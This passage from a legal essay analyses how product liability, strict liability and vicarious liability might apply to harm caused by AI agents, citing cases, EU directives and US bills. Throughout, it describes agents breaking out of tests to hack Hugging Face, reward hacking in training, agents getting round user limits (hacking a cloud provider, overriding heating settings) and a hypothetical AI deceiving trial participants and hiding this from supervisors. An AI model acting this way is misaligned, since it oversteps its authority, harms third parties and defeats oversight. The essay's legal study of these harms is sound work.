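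A product can also be defective because it lacks adequate instructions or warnings. For example, the company might have known that its agent sometimes opened installers' menus but never told customers to lock them. What the maker knew matters more in warning cases. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), an asbestos case, the California Supreme Court held that a manufacturer must warn only of risks that experts knew or could have known about when it distributed the product.

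Warnings do little to protect people who don't use the product. Anna could have followed the instructions and locked the menu, but the neighbour whose ceiling came down never saw them. He can still sue over a design or manufacturing defect, because California has let bystanders bring such claims since *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), in which a car with a faulty drive shaft swerved into another car.

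### Two tests for a defective design

Victims in California can prove a design defect in two ways, which the state's Supreme Court set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a case about a loading machine that became unstable on a slope. One is the consumer expectations test, under which a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Anna could probably meet this test easily, since people don't expect a heating agent to flood the house.

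*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes the same argument in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit by the parents of a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. But in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), about a car whose wheel crushed the driver's footwell in a crash, the California Supreme Court limited the consumer expectations test to products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. Few people have much idea how safely an AI agent should behave on a company's network. The test is also awkward for a new technology because a product can become less defective as its reputation gets worse. For example, if everyone came to expect AI agents to break rules, an agent that broke them would no longer fall short of expectations.

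The other test weighs the design's risks against its usefulness. For example, we can compare three designs of the heating agent over one winter, assuming 100,000 homes use it.

| Design | Floods | Flood damage | Added cost or lost benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can change any setting | 40 | $480,000 | None |
| The agent must ask the owner before changing a protected setting | 5 | $60,000 | $90,000 |
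| The agent can't control the heating | 0 | $0 | $6 million in lost savings on bills |

The first design is defective because the company should have used the second, which prevents $420,000 of damage for $90,000. The third would prevent every flood, but a reasonable alternative has to leave the product useful, and nobody would buy a heating agent that can't control the heating.

The risk-utility test for design defects applies the Hand formula to a product instead of a person's conduct, which brings back much of negligence. A jury that finds an AI agent's design defective has more or less found that a reasonable company would have chosen the safer alternative. The company can also argue, as in a negligence case, that nobody could have foreseen the risk when it sold the agent.

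The remaining differences favour Anna. She doesn't have to find out who at the company chose the design, or whether that person had read the test results. A shop that sold her the agent can be liable even if it had no way of knowing about the defect. Under *Barker*, once she shows that the design caused her loss, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In most states, she would have to prove that the risks outweigh the benefits.

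### When an agent does what its training rewarded

Anna asked her agent for a lower bill and got one, so it did not malfunction in the ordinary sense. If the company's training scored agents only on how much they saved, it strengthened this behaviour. OpenAI reported a similar problem in its account of the break-in at Hugging Face. It found that it had rewarded cheating in a training run for the main model.

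A victim would want to call such behaviour a manufacturing defect, because the developer's care would then be irrelevant. The companies' own statements help this argument. OpenAI's Jason Kwon told Australia's parliament that its models had acted "in ways they were not directed to", which sounds like a product that departed from its intended design. OpenAI also publishes a long description of how its models should behave, which a claimant could use as evidence of that design. A denial of intent that helps a company in a criminal court could therefore strengthen a product liability claim against it.

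Courts will probably find that a badly trained agent has a design defect, even if its developer did not intend the harmful behavior. Every copy of the model is the same, and its design includes the tasks and rewards that the developer chose for training. Similarly, a car whose brakes fail once in 10,000 stops because of how engineers designed them has a design defect, even though the engineers intended the brakes to work.

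The victim must then propose a reasonable alternative design. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) questions whether AI products fit this requirement, because nobody programs a particular output. It quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that developers have "no idea, at a specific or precise level" why a generative system makes the choices it does. A victim can hardly propose a better design if the developer can't identify what part of the system caused the harm.

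Proving that an alternative design would have been safer is seriously difficult only if the alternative has to be a change inside the neural network. For instance, a claimant might argue that OpenAI should have trained its model on tasks that didn't reward cheating. To prove that this would have produced a safer agent of similar ability, someone would have to train one, and only a handful of companies could afford to.

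Changes to the safeguards around a model are much easier to test than changes to the model itself. A developer can give an agent fewer permissions, make it ask before doing anything irreversible, or run a second program that monitors it. Experts can run the agent 1,000 times with the change and 1,000 times without it, then compare the number of accidents, without modelling how the agent works internally. In OpenAI's own tests, its model attacked nearby systems far less often with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software, which suggests that such changes can have large effects.

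OpenAI could fairly reply that a laboratory hacking test is supposed to show what a model does without those restraints, but a company selling a heating agent could not make the same argument.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

None of these tests applies unless an AI system is a product, and American courts have usually reserved product liability for physical things. The most important ruling on AI concerns Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to chatbots playing fictional characters. Sewell Setzer, aged 14, became attached to a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in 2024, shortly after a conversation in which the chatbot urged him to come home. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida that October.

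Character Technologies argued that its app was a service and that product liability does not cover words or ideas. Judge Anne Conway rejected the first argument in May 2025 and accepted part of the second. Earlier courts had refused to treat the content of violent video games and the game *Dungeons & Dragons* as products, but a Florida court had treated the Lyft app as a product when a pedestrian claimed that its design had distracted the driver who hit him.

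Conway therefore held that Character.AI was a product for claims arising from defects in the app's design, but not for claims arising from the ideas or expressions in it. Garcia alleged that the app didn't check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its characters behave like people. Conway also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

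Her distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot, because a chatbot's design does harm mostly through the words it produces. It should be easier to apply to agents. When an agent switches off a thermostat's minimum setting or deletes a database, the damage comes from a command that a machine carried out, and no person had to be persuaded first.

The ruling also affects companies that build models for others. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology and computing infrastructure to Character.AI. Conway let her pursue Google as a component maker, which could be liable if its component was defective or if it had substantially helped to build that component into a defective product. A developer whose model runs inside another firm's agent could face the same claim.

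State of mind still mattered to some of Garcia's other claims. To show that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies, Garcia had to allege that Google actually knew about the defective product, and the judge thought that references to Google's internal research were enough. The judge dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let the claims for defective design and failure to warn go ahead without any allegation that somebody wanted to hurt a child.

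Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) treats the decision as confirming that courts are extending this approach from social media to AI. "Confirming" is too strong for one ruling by one trial judge, who had to assume at that stage that Garcia's allegations were true. Conway refused in July 2025 to let the defendants appeal early, and the parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026, before any jury heard the case. No appeal court has therefore reviewed Conway's reasoning. Rinkerman's *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (2026) describes the settlement terms as largely undisclosed. The court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Google and Character.AI also agreed "in principle"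 to settle with other families, according to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026).

### The ChatGPT cases in California

The next ruling may come from San Francisco, where a judge is handling a group of suits against OpenAI (JCCP 5431). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) brought together 12 cases on 3 February. OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raine family and a bank suing for a dead woman's estate opposed it.

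The lawyers who asked for coordination say that ChatGPT fosters psychological dependency by design, through its memory for intimate details, humanlike manner, tendency to agree with users, attempts to prolong conversations and constant availability. They also allege that OpenAI tested it too little and failed to warn people. The lawyers apply Conway's distinction by describing nearly everything as a feature of the product and very little as something ChatGPT said.

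The court calls the group the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", but the name does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI's filings describe it as "a software-based service", National Law Review notes. Californian judges have differed on whether social media is a product. In 2023, a state judge found that Facebook was more like a service, while a federal judge decided to assess separately whether each feature resembled a product.

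The orders reported so far concern how the litigation is organised. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead it and warned them to cooperate, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Lawyers filed four more suits on 14 October and expect them to join the group, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. KQED's recent *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* still treats whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible as an open question.

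A state court and a federal court may separately decide whether the same version of ChatGPT is a product, and the federal court might decide first. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. Her estate, represented by the bank, sued in state court, and his estate sued separately in federal court. Courthouse News reports that both estates claim strict liability for defective design and failure to warn. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss the federal case or wait for the state one. He refused on 13 April because he had "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

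Adams's case is relevant to AI agents because she was a bystander. So was Tiru Chabba, who died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. His family says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the shooting and that OpenAI should have designed it to refer dangerous conversations to a human. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is strong against any suggestion that OpenAI took part in the crime, but weaker against the design claim, which depends on whether the company should have expected some users to plan violence and whether a safer design was available.

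In all these cases, a person acted after talking to a chatbot, so none of them will settle how the law treats an agent that causes the harm itself. But a ruling that ChatGPT is a product would make it hard to argue that an agent is not one.

A company's knowledge becomes relevant again when a jury considers punitive damages. Rinkerman lists situations in which American juries have awarded them in product cases, such as when a company knew of a danger and gave no warning, or knew of an increased risk and failed to study it properly. OpenAI's records of its early warnings would be more useful to a claimant seeking punitive damages than to one trying to prove that a design was defective.

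### The EU Product Liability Directive

American judges are still arguing about whether software is a product, but the European Union has settled the question by legislation. Directive 2024/2853, which replaces a 1985 product liability law, expressly makes software a product, whether it comes on a device or customers use it over the internet. Its preamble names AI systems and treats their developers as manufacturers. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

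Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside commercial activity. A hobbyist who publishes an open-source model for free is therefore not liable, but a company that builds the model into a paid heating agent is liable for defects in the whole product, including the model.

The cutoff date is harder to apply to a cloud model that went on sale in 2025 and changes every month than to a toaster. Under the directive, a substantially modified product can count as new, so a large update after 9 December could bring an older model under the new rules.

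A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, its foreseeable use, the needs of the people it is meant for, its cybersecurity, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm", so a developer is unlikely to escape liability just because it did not expect the behaviour.

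Suppose Anna lives in Vienna and bought her heating agent in January 2027. She must prove that it was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. The company has the logs, the test results and the engineers, so the directive helps her in two ways.

The first is disclosure of evidence. Once Anna has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence. The judge must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate and must protect trade secrets. American claimants already have broad rights of this kind, but in much of Europe they are new. The company can also ask for evidence from Anna, such as the instructions she gave the agent.

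The directive also lets the court presume part of her case.

| If Anna shows that | The court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose evidence it had to disclose | The agent was defective |
| The agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The agent was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The agent was defective |
| The agent was defective and the damage is typical of such a defect | The defect caused the damage |
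| Proof is excessively difficult for technical reasons, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last presumption was written with AI in mind, and the preamble gives machine learning as an example of the complexity that can justify it. Anna would not have to explain how a neural network came to open an installer's menu. But she would still have to show that a defect was likely, and the company can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with a log showing that Anna had switched off the minimum setting herself.

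The company has a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the agent's defect impossible to discover, although member states can remove this defence in some circumstances. In a 1997 case about the same defence under the old law, the EU's Court of Justice held that the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of industry practice or what the particular manufacturer knew.

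A developer could try to describe the defect narrowly, as a tendency to open one menu on one brand of thermostat. If courts accept descriptions like that, almost every AI accident will involve an undiscoverable defect. A broader description seems more sensible, and after the publicity of 2026, no developer can plausibly say that scientists did not know agents get round restrictions to finish a task. The defence also covers the period when the manufacturer still controls the product, as it generally does with a cloud agent, so the company has to keep up with what researchers discover after the sale.

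### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for lawsuits based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a victim proved that a developer or user was at fault, courts could in some circumstances have presumed that the fault caused what the AI system did.

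The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Companies could have used it, whereas the EU's reformed Product Liability Directive, which some critics thought made the AI directive unnecessary, compensates only individuals. A European company harmed by an AI agent must therefore rely mostly on contracts and each country's ordinary fault-based liability law.

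### Applying both regimes to Hugging Face

The Product Liability Directive would give Hugging Face nothing for the July break-in, even if every server had been in Paris.

| Question under the EU directive | Hugging Face, July 2026 | Anna in Vienna, January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Who suffered the loss? | A company | A human being |
| Had the maker supplied the product? | No, the main model was for internal research | Yes, she bought it |
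| Does the date fit? | No | Yes |
| What was the loss? | Servers used for business, and staff time | Floors at home |
| Can the victim claim? | No | Yes, if the agent was defective |

Timing will no longer protect developers, but the other obstacles will remain. Victims may be able to get around the one about supply, because the directive also covers products "put into service", which includes a product's first commercial use in the EU by a company that never sold it. If a developer ran an unreleased agent in Dublin for its own business and the agent damaged somebody's home computer, the victim could argue that the developer had put it into service. It is unclear whether a laboratory test counts as commercial use.

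Hugging Face's users are human beings, but they would also have trouble claiming under the directive. It covers the destruction or corruption of personal data, and OpenAI's agents mostly copied it. According to the preamble, an invasion of privacy does not by itself create liability. Those users would have a better claim under the GDPR.

In the United States, Hugging Face could bring a product liability claim even though it is a company and was a bystander. It would probably lose, because strict product liability applies to those who sell or otherwise distribute a product. The power tool in Greenman was on the market, whereas OpenAI had not released its research model. Courts have extended the rule to businesses that lease products, but a lessor still supplies the product to someone. If customers were already using GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the break-in, their version had more safeguards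 enabled. Hugging Face would also have to show damage to its property, which would be as hard as in a negligence claim.

Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, mostly over claims that its products were safe. Bernard and Hendrix note that Iowa added a separate count about the testing of autonomous agents.

A developer faces the strictest duties over the version of an AI system it has tested, filtered and sold, and looser ones over the version it runs internally with the safeguards off. The purpose of product liability helps explain this odd result. Legislators and judges designed it for buyers and bystanders who encounter a finished product and have no say in how it was made, and they left a company's conduct on its own premises to other rules.

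Consumers are also less well protected than the comparison with Hugging Face suggests. Both regimes cover injury and damage to property, and the EU directive adds medically recognised psychological harm, but neither covers most purely financial losses. Neither the man whose agent committed him to a sponsorship in Davos nor the stranger who lost a place on a gym's waiting list would receive compensation. If Anna's agent wiped her laptop, the EU directive would cover her family photographs but not her business accounts. If a company owned the flat below hers and ran a dental surgery there, it could not use the directive to claim for water damage to its ceiling, even though the damage would be the same.

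## Strict and vicarious liability without fault

Product liability covers what a company sells, so it does little to help someone harmed by an agent that its developer was still testing. Older rules, which judges developed for things like wild animals, reservoirs and dynamite, cover what people keep or do on their own premises. Judges also make employers pay for wrongs that employees commit at work. Under both sets of rules, a defendant may have to pay even if it meant no harm and took every sensible precaution.

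### Wild animals and escaping water

A person who keeps a tiger must pay if it mauls somebody, however strong the cage was. Except in places such as California, dog owners usually pay only if they were careless or knew their dog was dangerous. Solicitors Journal explains the difference by saying that a wild animal's keeper has brought an inherently unpredictable risk into the community.

Judges normally sort animals by species when deciding strict liability. In *Rhodes v. MacHugh* (2015), included in Open Casebook's *Modern Strict Liability*, a man injured by his neighbour's ram asked a Washington appeal court to make ram owners strictly liable. He lost, but the court discussed the American Law Institute's suggestion that judges might one day single out the more dangerous sex of a species. A court could similarly accept that most AI agents are harmless and still apply a stricter rule to an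 agent trained to hack.

In the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir. The contractors found disused mine shafts and did not seal them properly, so the water burst through and flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner had to pay even though he had not been careless himself. Under the rule from this case, someone who brings a dangerous thing onto his land for an unusual purpose is liable if it escapes and does damage.

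Some of the Singapore lawyers whom IMDA convened found it useful to compare an AI agent escaping its sandbox to water escaping a reservoir, as in Rylands v Fletcher. Others hesitated to call AI agents dangerous things. English courts would object more fundamentally that the rule in Rylands protects land and people's use of it, so it covers a flooded mine but probably not a hacked server in a rented data centre.

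### Abnormally dangerous activities

American courts have a broader rule for "abnormally dangerous" or "ultrahazardous" activities, of which blasting with dynamite is the standard example. According to the Illinois Courts' model jury instruction *Ultrahazardous Activities*, a person who carries on such an activity is liable "regardless of the amount of care used".

The Restatement (Second) of Torts, which Sykes (2007) quotes in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, lists six factors for judges to consider when deciding which activities qualify for strict liability. The table applies them to a developer that tests a highly capable hacking agent with its safeguards reduced.

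| Factor | For strict liability | Against strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of some harm to people, land or belongings | OpenAI's agents had already reached the internet without permission | Copied data may not count as harm to belongings |
| Any harm is likely to be great | An agent could break into a hospital | Most known break-ins have caused modest losses |
| Reasonable care cannot remove the risk | Agents find flaws that nobody knew about | Developers can isolate a test or have staff watch it |
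| The activity is uncommon | Few companies can build such agents | Security firms test hacking tools every day |
| The place is unsuitable | The test computers had a route to the internet | A secure laboratory is probably the best place available |
| The danger outweighs the value to the community | Strangers bear a risk they never accepted | Developers need the results to design safeguards |

Judges weigh these factors together, but many treat the reasonable-care factor as decisive, according to vLex's *Section 16.35 Reasonable Care Would Have Removed the Danger* (2016). In *Marmo v. IBP* (2005), a federal judge in Nebraska found no evidence that due care would have failed to control emissions from a company's plant, and this weighed against strict liability.

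This would be awkward for Hugging Face, because the evidence that OpenAI was careless, such as its decision to restart the tests two days after finding a compromise, also suggests that more care would have prevented the break-in.

The missing safeguards, which Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026) calls "guardrails", are harder to classify. If safeguards are an ordinary precaution, leaving them off looks like negligence. But OpenAI could not have measured the models' full hacking ability with them on, so a court might treat their absence as part of the activity, which would help a claim for strict liability.

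The newer Restatement (Third), which Lewis & Clark Law School reprints in a class handout, has only two requirements. The activity must be uncommon, and it must create a "highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone takes reasonable care. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University and an advocate of strict liability for AI, says training and deploying the most advanced models is clearly uncommon because it takes enormous computing power. He expects the dispute to be about how much risk remains despite reasonable care.

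The first half of his argument is weaker than it looks. The American Law Institute's commentary treats supplying electricity as common even where only one company does it, because the wires reach nearly every home. AI agents are becoming common in the same way, although hacking tests with reduced safeguards are not. Shavell (2024) would drop the requirement that an activity be uncommon. He calls the requirement a serious mistake because it exempts every dangerous activity that is common.

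The newer test also drops the activity's value to the community. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers. His prediction is most likely to hold in states that still follow the older list, which includes that value.

The requirement of physical harm may be a bigger obstacle for victims of hacking. Porcaro wants courts to treat advanced AI as ultrahazardous, but he admits that courts have traditionally looked for a risk of injury or property damage and would have to stretch the rule to cover stolen data. He expects the rule to be easier to apply when a cyberattack has physical effects. A claim over the July break-in would probably fail, but a claim would be much stronger if an agent escaped from a well-guarded test and shut down a hospital's equipment.

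Strict liability also covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. If a lorry carrying dynamite runs over a pedestrian without exploding, the victim has to prove negligence. If strict liability applied to an AI agent's hacking test, it would cover a break-in, which is the obvious danger of such a test, but not a libellous email from the same agent.

### The caged tiger

Ivanti lawyer Jack Nelson compared AI developers to a tiger's owner. He told Tucker that the owner is responsible because she knew what the tiger could do and didn't lock the cage, which is an argument based on fault. The law on wild animals is stricter, since she would have to pay even if she had locked it. Nelson also said he might not go so far as to call the models "tigers without locks".

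A tiger's owner cannot predict whom it will attack or when, but she knows that tigers attack people, and this general knowledge is what matters for AI developers too. She also decides how strong the cage is, while her neighbours have no control over it. Developers have even more control than she does, because they shape the system's behaviour as well as its safeguards. OpenAI, for example, rewarded cheating in training.

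The comparison between AI models and dangerous animals is weaker when we consider what people would lose by giving them up. If strict liability persuades people not to keep tigers, the public loses very little. Giving up a model that can break into a server would also mean losing a tool that can find the flaw so that the server's owner can fix it. But usefulness alone doesn't rule out strict liability, because dynamite is useful too and blasters still pay for the damage they do, even when they are not at fault.

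A tiger also usually has one keeper, whereas an AI agent may involve a company that develops the model, another that builds its safeguards, a third that offers it to the public and a user whose actions lead to the harm. The law on wild animals doesn't establish how to divide liability among those four.

Finally, one AI model can run many agents at once, while a tiger is a single animal that its owner has some chance of recapturing. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and they ran on just two models. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), anyone can copy them and the developer cannot recall the copies.

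### Whether an agent is like an employee

Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if the employer chose and supervised them carefully. In *Insuring emerging risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) suggest that courts could extend this doctrine to AI agents that act for their designers or users.

Control is part of what makes someone an employee. A restaurant usually pays for accidents caused by its waiter but not for those caused by an independent plumber, because it can tell the waiter how to do his job. By this standard, an AI agent is an employee. OpenAI chose its agents' instructions, tools and working conditions, and could switch the agents off.

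The scope of employment is harder to define. In *Joel v Morison* (1834), a servant driving his master's cart knocked down a pedestrian. The judge said the master would be liable if the servant had made a detour while on his master's business, but not if he was "going on a frolic of his own".

An employee who breaks the employer's rules may still be acting within the scope of employment, rather than on a frolic of his own. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), the company had given its drivers printed instructions not to race or obstruct other buses. One driver pulled across the path of a rival bus to keep it from reaching passengers, and damaged it. The company had to pay because he was doing its work, although in a way it had forbidden.

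If courts treated agents as employees, the agents in the Hugging Face break-in would resemble the bus driver, because they broke their instructions to do well on a test that OpenAI had set. The break-in could not have raised their scores, but an employee who misunderstands what his boss rewards is still acting in the course of his employment. The gym assistant that removed a stranger from a waiting list is an even clearer example, since it was trying to give its user exactly what he had asked for.

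An agent's conduct would be closer to a frolic if it were unrelated to the agent's task. IMDA mentions an agent that began diverting computing power to mine cryptocurrency. If mining had nothing to do with its task, its developer could call this a frolic. The victim's claim would then weaken as the agent's behaviour became more alarming, which is a bad result. Some American courts could avoid this result by considering whether the wrong was a foreseeable risk of the employer's business.

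Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for a wrong committed by an employee, but an AI agent cannot commit a wrong because it is not a legal person. According to Solicitors Journal, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce therefore considers the doctrine difficult to apply directly to AI. An employer can still be liable if a human employee uses AI carelessly at work, but the victim would then have to find a careless person, such as an engineer.

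Courts would also have to decide what counts as carelessness by an agent. They could compare the agent with a careful person or with other agents, and the answers could differ because agents make some mistakes no person would make and avoid others that people often make. Legislatures can solve both problems by telling courts to judge an agent's conduct as if it were a person's. Bills in two states, which closely follow Weil's ideas, would do this.

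### Weil's case for strict liability

Developers profit from releasing risky AI systems while other people bear much of the risk. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that developers should have to pay for that risk. He prefers liability to a tax. A tax works for carbon emissions because the damage from each ton is fairly predictable, but the risk from an AI system is much harder to measure in advance, and people can often trace the harm to a particular system afterwards.

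He prefers strict liability to negligence partly because it is simpler, since a court doesn't have to work out what reasonable care means in a technical field where practice is still forming. Strict liability also gives developers a reason to look for safer methods that are not yet established, whereas negligence only requires them to use the established ones.

Making companies pay for harm afterwards does not work if the harm is enormous. A company that caused a trillion dollars of damage would go bankrupt, and there might be no working courts in which to sue it. Weil therefore wants courts to charge companies for such risks earlier, after "near misses" in which an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic.

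He imagines an AI system running a trial of a risky drug. When it can't find enough volunteers honestly, it deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. A jury finds that deploying the system also created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion.

0.2% × $1 trillion = $2 billion

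$2 billion ÷ 100 participants = $20 million each

Every participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. A legislature could limit such windfalls by sending part of the money to an AI safety fund, an idea Weil discusses in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*.

Under present law, punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, which Weil thinks few victims of AI could prove. He would allow them after ordinary negligence or even without fault, and says state courts could make this change themselves. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times compensation. In Weil's example, they are 200 times compensation. At nine times, the participants would share $90 million, less than 5% of what he thinks the developer should pay.

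If courts dropped the requirement of malice or recklessness, punitive damages would be closer to a price than a punishment. A careful company could owe $2 billion without having done anything shameful. That may be good policy, but "punitive" would be a misleading name, and newspapers would report the verdict as a finding of serious wrongdoing.

The jury's estimate of the chance of catastrophe is the weakest part of the plan. If the jury put it at 0.02%, each participant would get $2 million instead of $20 million, and nobody knows how to choose between those figures. Weil replies that every safety policy depends on some estimate of the risk, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. That is true, but a jury that sees an agent lie to patients learns only that it is misaligned, not whether the chance of disaster was one in 500 or one in 5,000.

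Weil accepts that his approach cannot charge for catastrophes that come without smaller accidents as a warning, or deal with racing between companies. LawAI explains that if one laboratory's progress leads another to hurry and cause an accident, nobody could reasonably hold the first laboratory liable.

### Strict-liability bills in the United States

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), or H 8052, is the best example of a bill that takes Weil's approach. Suppose a user asks an agent for a seat on a full flight, and the agent breaks into the airline's computers to get one. Under the bill, the developer would have to pay for the damage however careful it had been, because a person who did the same thing would have committed a crime. The developer would not have to pay if the user had wanted the break-in or had carelessly caused it.

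If a claim requires intent or knowledge, the court would presume that the agent had the state of mind a person acting the same way would have had. The developer could try to rebut this with evidence, but it could not argue that AI systems cannot have mental states. The bill would settle by statute much of what LASST is trying to establish in its lawsuit against OpenAI.

The developer would have a complete defence if the agent had met the standard of care for a human doing the same job, or if it had merely performed badly, for example by failing to find a seat. Liability would therefore be strict for the developer but would still depend on fault in the agent's conduct. Both defences would also apply to claims under existing law, which could leave some victims worse off than they are now. For example, a developer that had ignored a cheap safety fix might escape an ordinary negligence claim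 because its agent had behaved as well as a careful person.

The bill would be awkward to apply to OpenAI's break-in, because OpenAI was arguably both the developer and the user. OpenAI could avoid strict liability by proving that it had been a careless user, but the victim could then sue it for negligence.

An earlier Rhode Island version covered only people who were not using the AI system. Weil called it "balanced" and "innovation-friendly" in a statement from the Rhode Island General Assembly (2025). A similar New York bill covers only models that cost more than $100 million to train (BillTrack50, *NY A08833*, 2025).

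Federal proposals rely more on fault, except for the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the act would impose strict liability for defective AI products but use a reasonable-person standard for warnings.

Hawley's newer bill with Chris Murphy, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) sets out its terms. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they failed to use reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. The test for developers is close to negligence, an unusually low bar for a crime. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison.

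| Bill | Basis of liability | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island H 8052 | Strict for developers, if a person would have committed a wrong | A committee held it for further study on 26 March 2026 |
| New York A8833 | Similar, but only for expensive models and harm to non-users | It went to a committee on 7 January 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | Strict for defective products | Senators introduced it in 2025 |
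| AI Agent Accountability Act | Knowledge for operators, carelessness for developers | Senators introduced it around 1 October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Would make it easier for third parties to sue developers | Lori Trahan published a draft on 7 October 2026 |

The date for Rhode Island comes from BillTrack50 (2026). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes the CLAIM Act as draft legislation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House wants lawsuits instead of new rules to keep AI safe, but that experts doubt American law covers rogue agents. If the experts are right, relying on lawsuits without changing the law would leave some victims with no legal grounds to sue.

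### Singapore's midnight booking

IMDA's discussion paper of May 2026 tests negligence and strict liability on an imaginary case. Alice asks an AI assistant to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. The assistant needs her details from a document stored with a cloud company, but the service is down for maintenance. Alice has told the assistant to check with her before doing anything high-impact. Its written reasoning shows that it would have asked, but she is asleep and the class might fill up, so it hacks the cloud company. The hack causes more downtime and exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers have their identities stolen.

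The cloud company could easily lose a negligence claim. It had no close relationship with the firm that supplied the assistant, and a court might think hacking was too remote from booking a class. The working group also considered the possibility that the break-in had happened even though everyone had taken reasonable care.

Under strict liability, the law could make the model's developer, the assistant's supplier and any business deploying it jointly responsible. A victim could claim against any of them, and they would then divide the cost among themselves. Dividing it could take years of technical argument, so the law could also name one company to pay first and recover the others' shares later.

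The group disagreed about whether this would be wise. Some members liked that victims would not have to work out who had caused what. Others worried that companies would face unlimited claims, that users would become careless, and that responsible developers would be treated like irresponsible ones. The group also discussed compromises, such as capping damages, applying the rule only to high-risk uses, or limiting how far down a chain of victims liability extends. Under a narrow limit, liability might extend to the cloud company's losses but not to those of the customers whose data leaked.

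The paper does not recommend a rule. Most of the group thought existing law could handle many cases, and they left unforeseeable actions by agents for further study. This leaves a large gap, because the choice between negligence and strict liability matters most for unforeseeable actions.

### Useful systems and open models

Under strict liability, careful developers should have fewer accidents than careless ones and so pay less, which weakens the objection that the rule treats both alike. A more serious concern is that strict liability could keep useful systems off the market. Weil replies that it would discourage only systems whose risks exceed their expected benefits, and that governments can subsidise systems that benefit the wider public.

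That reply assumes that governments are good at choosing what to subsidise. A better solution is to limit strict liability to conduct that would be a wrong if a person did it, as the Rhode Island bill does. A developer would then be liable for break-ins by its system but not for every disappointing answer the system gives.

Ramakrishnan objects on different grounds, arguing that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. This applies to negligence as well as strict liability, so he also wants regulators or independent experts to check what developers do. Discouraging disclosure is a real danger, since much of what the public knows about the Hugging Face break-in came from OpenAI itself.

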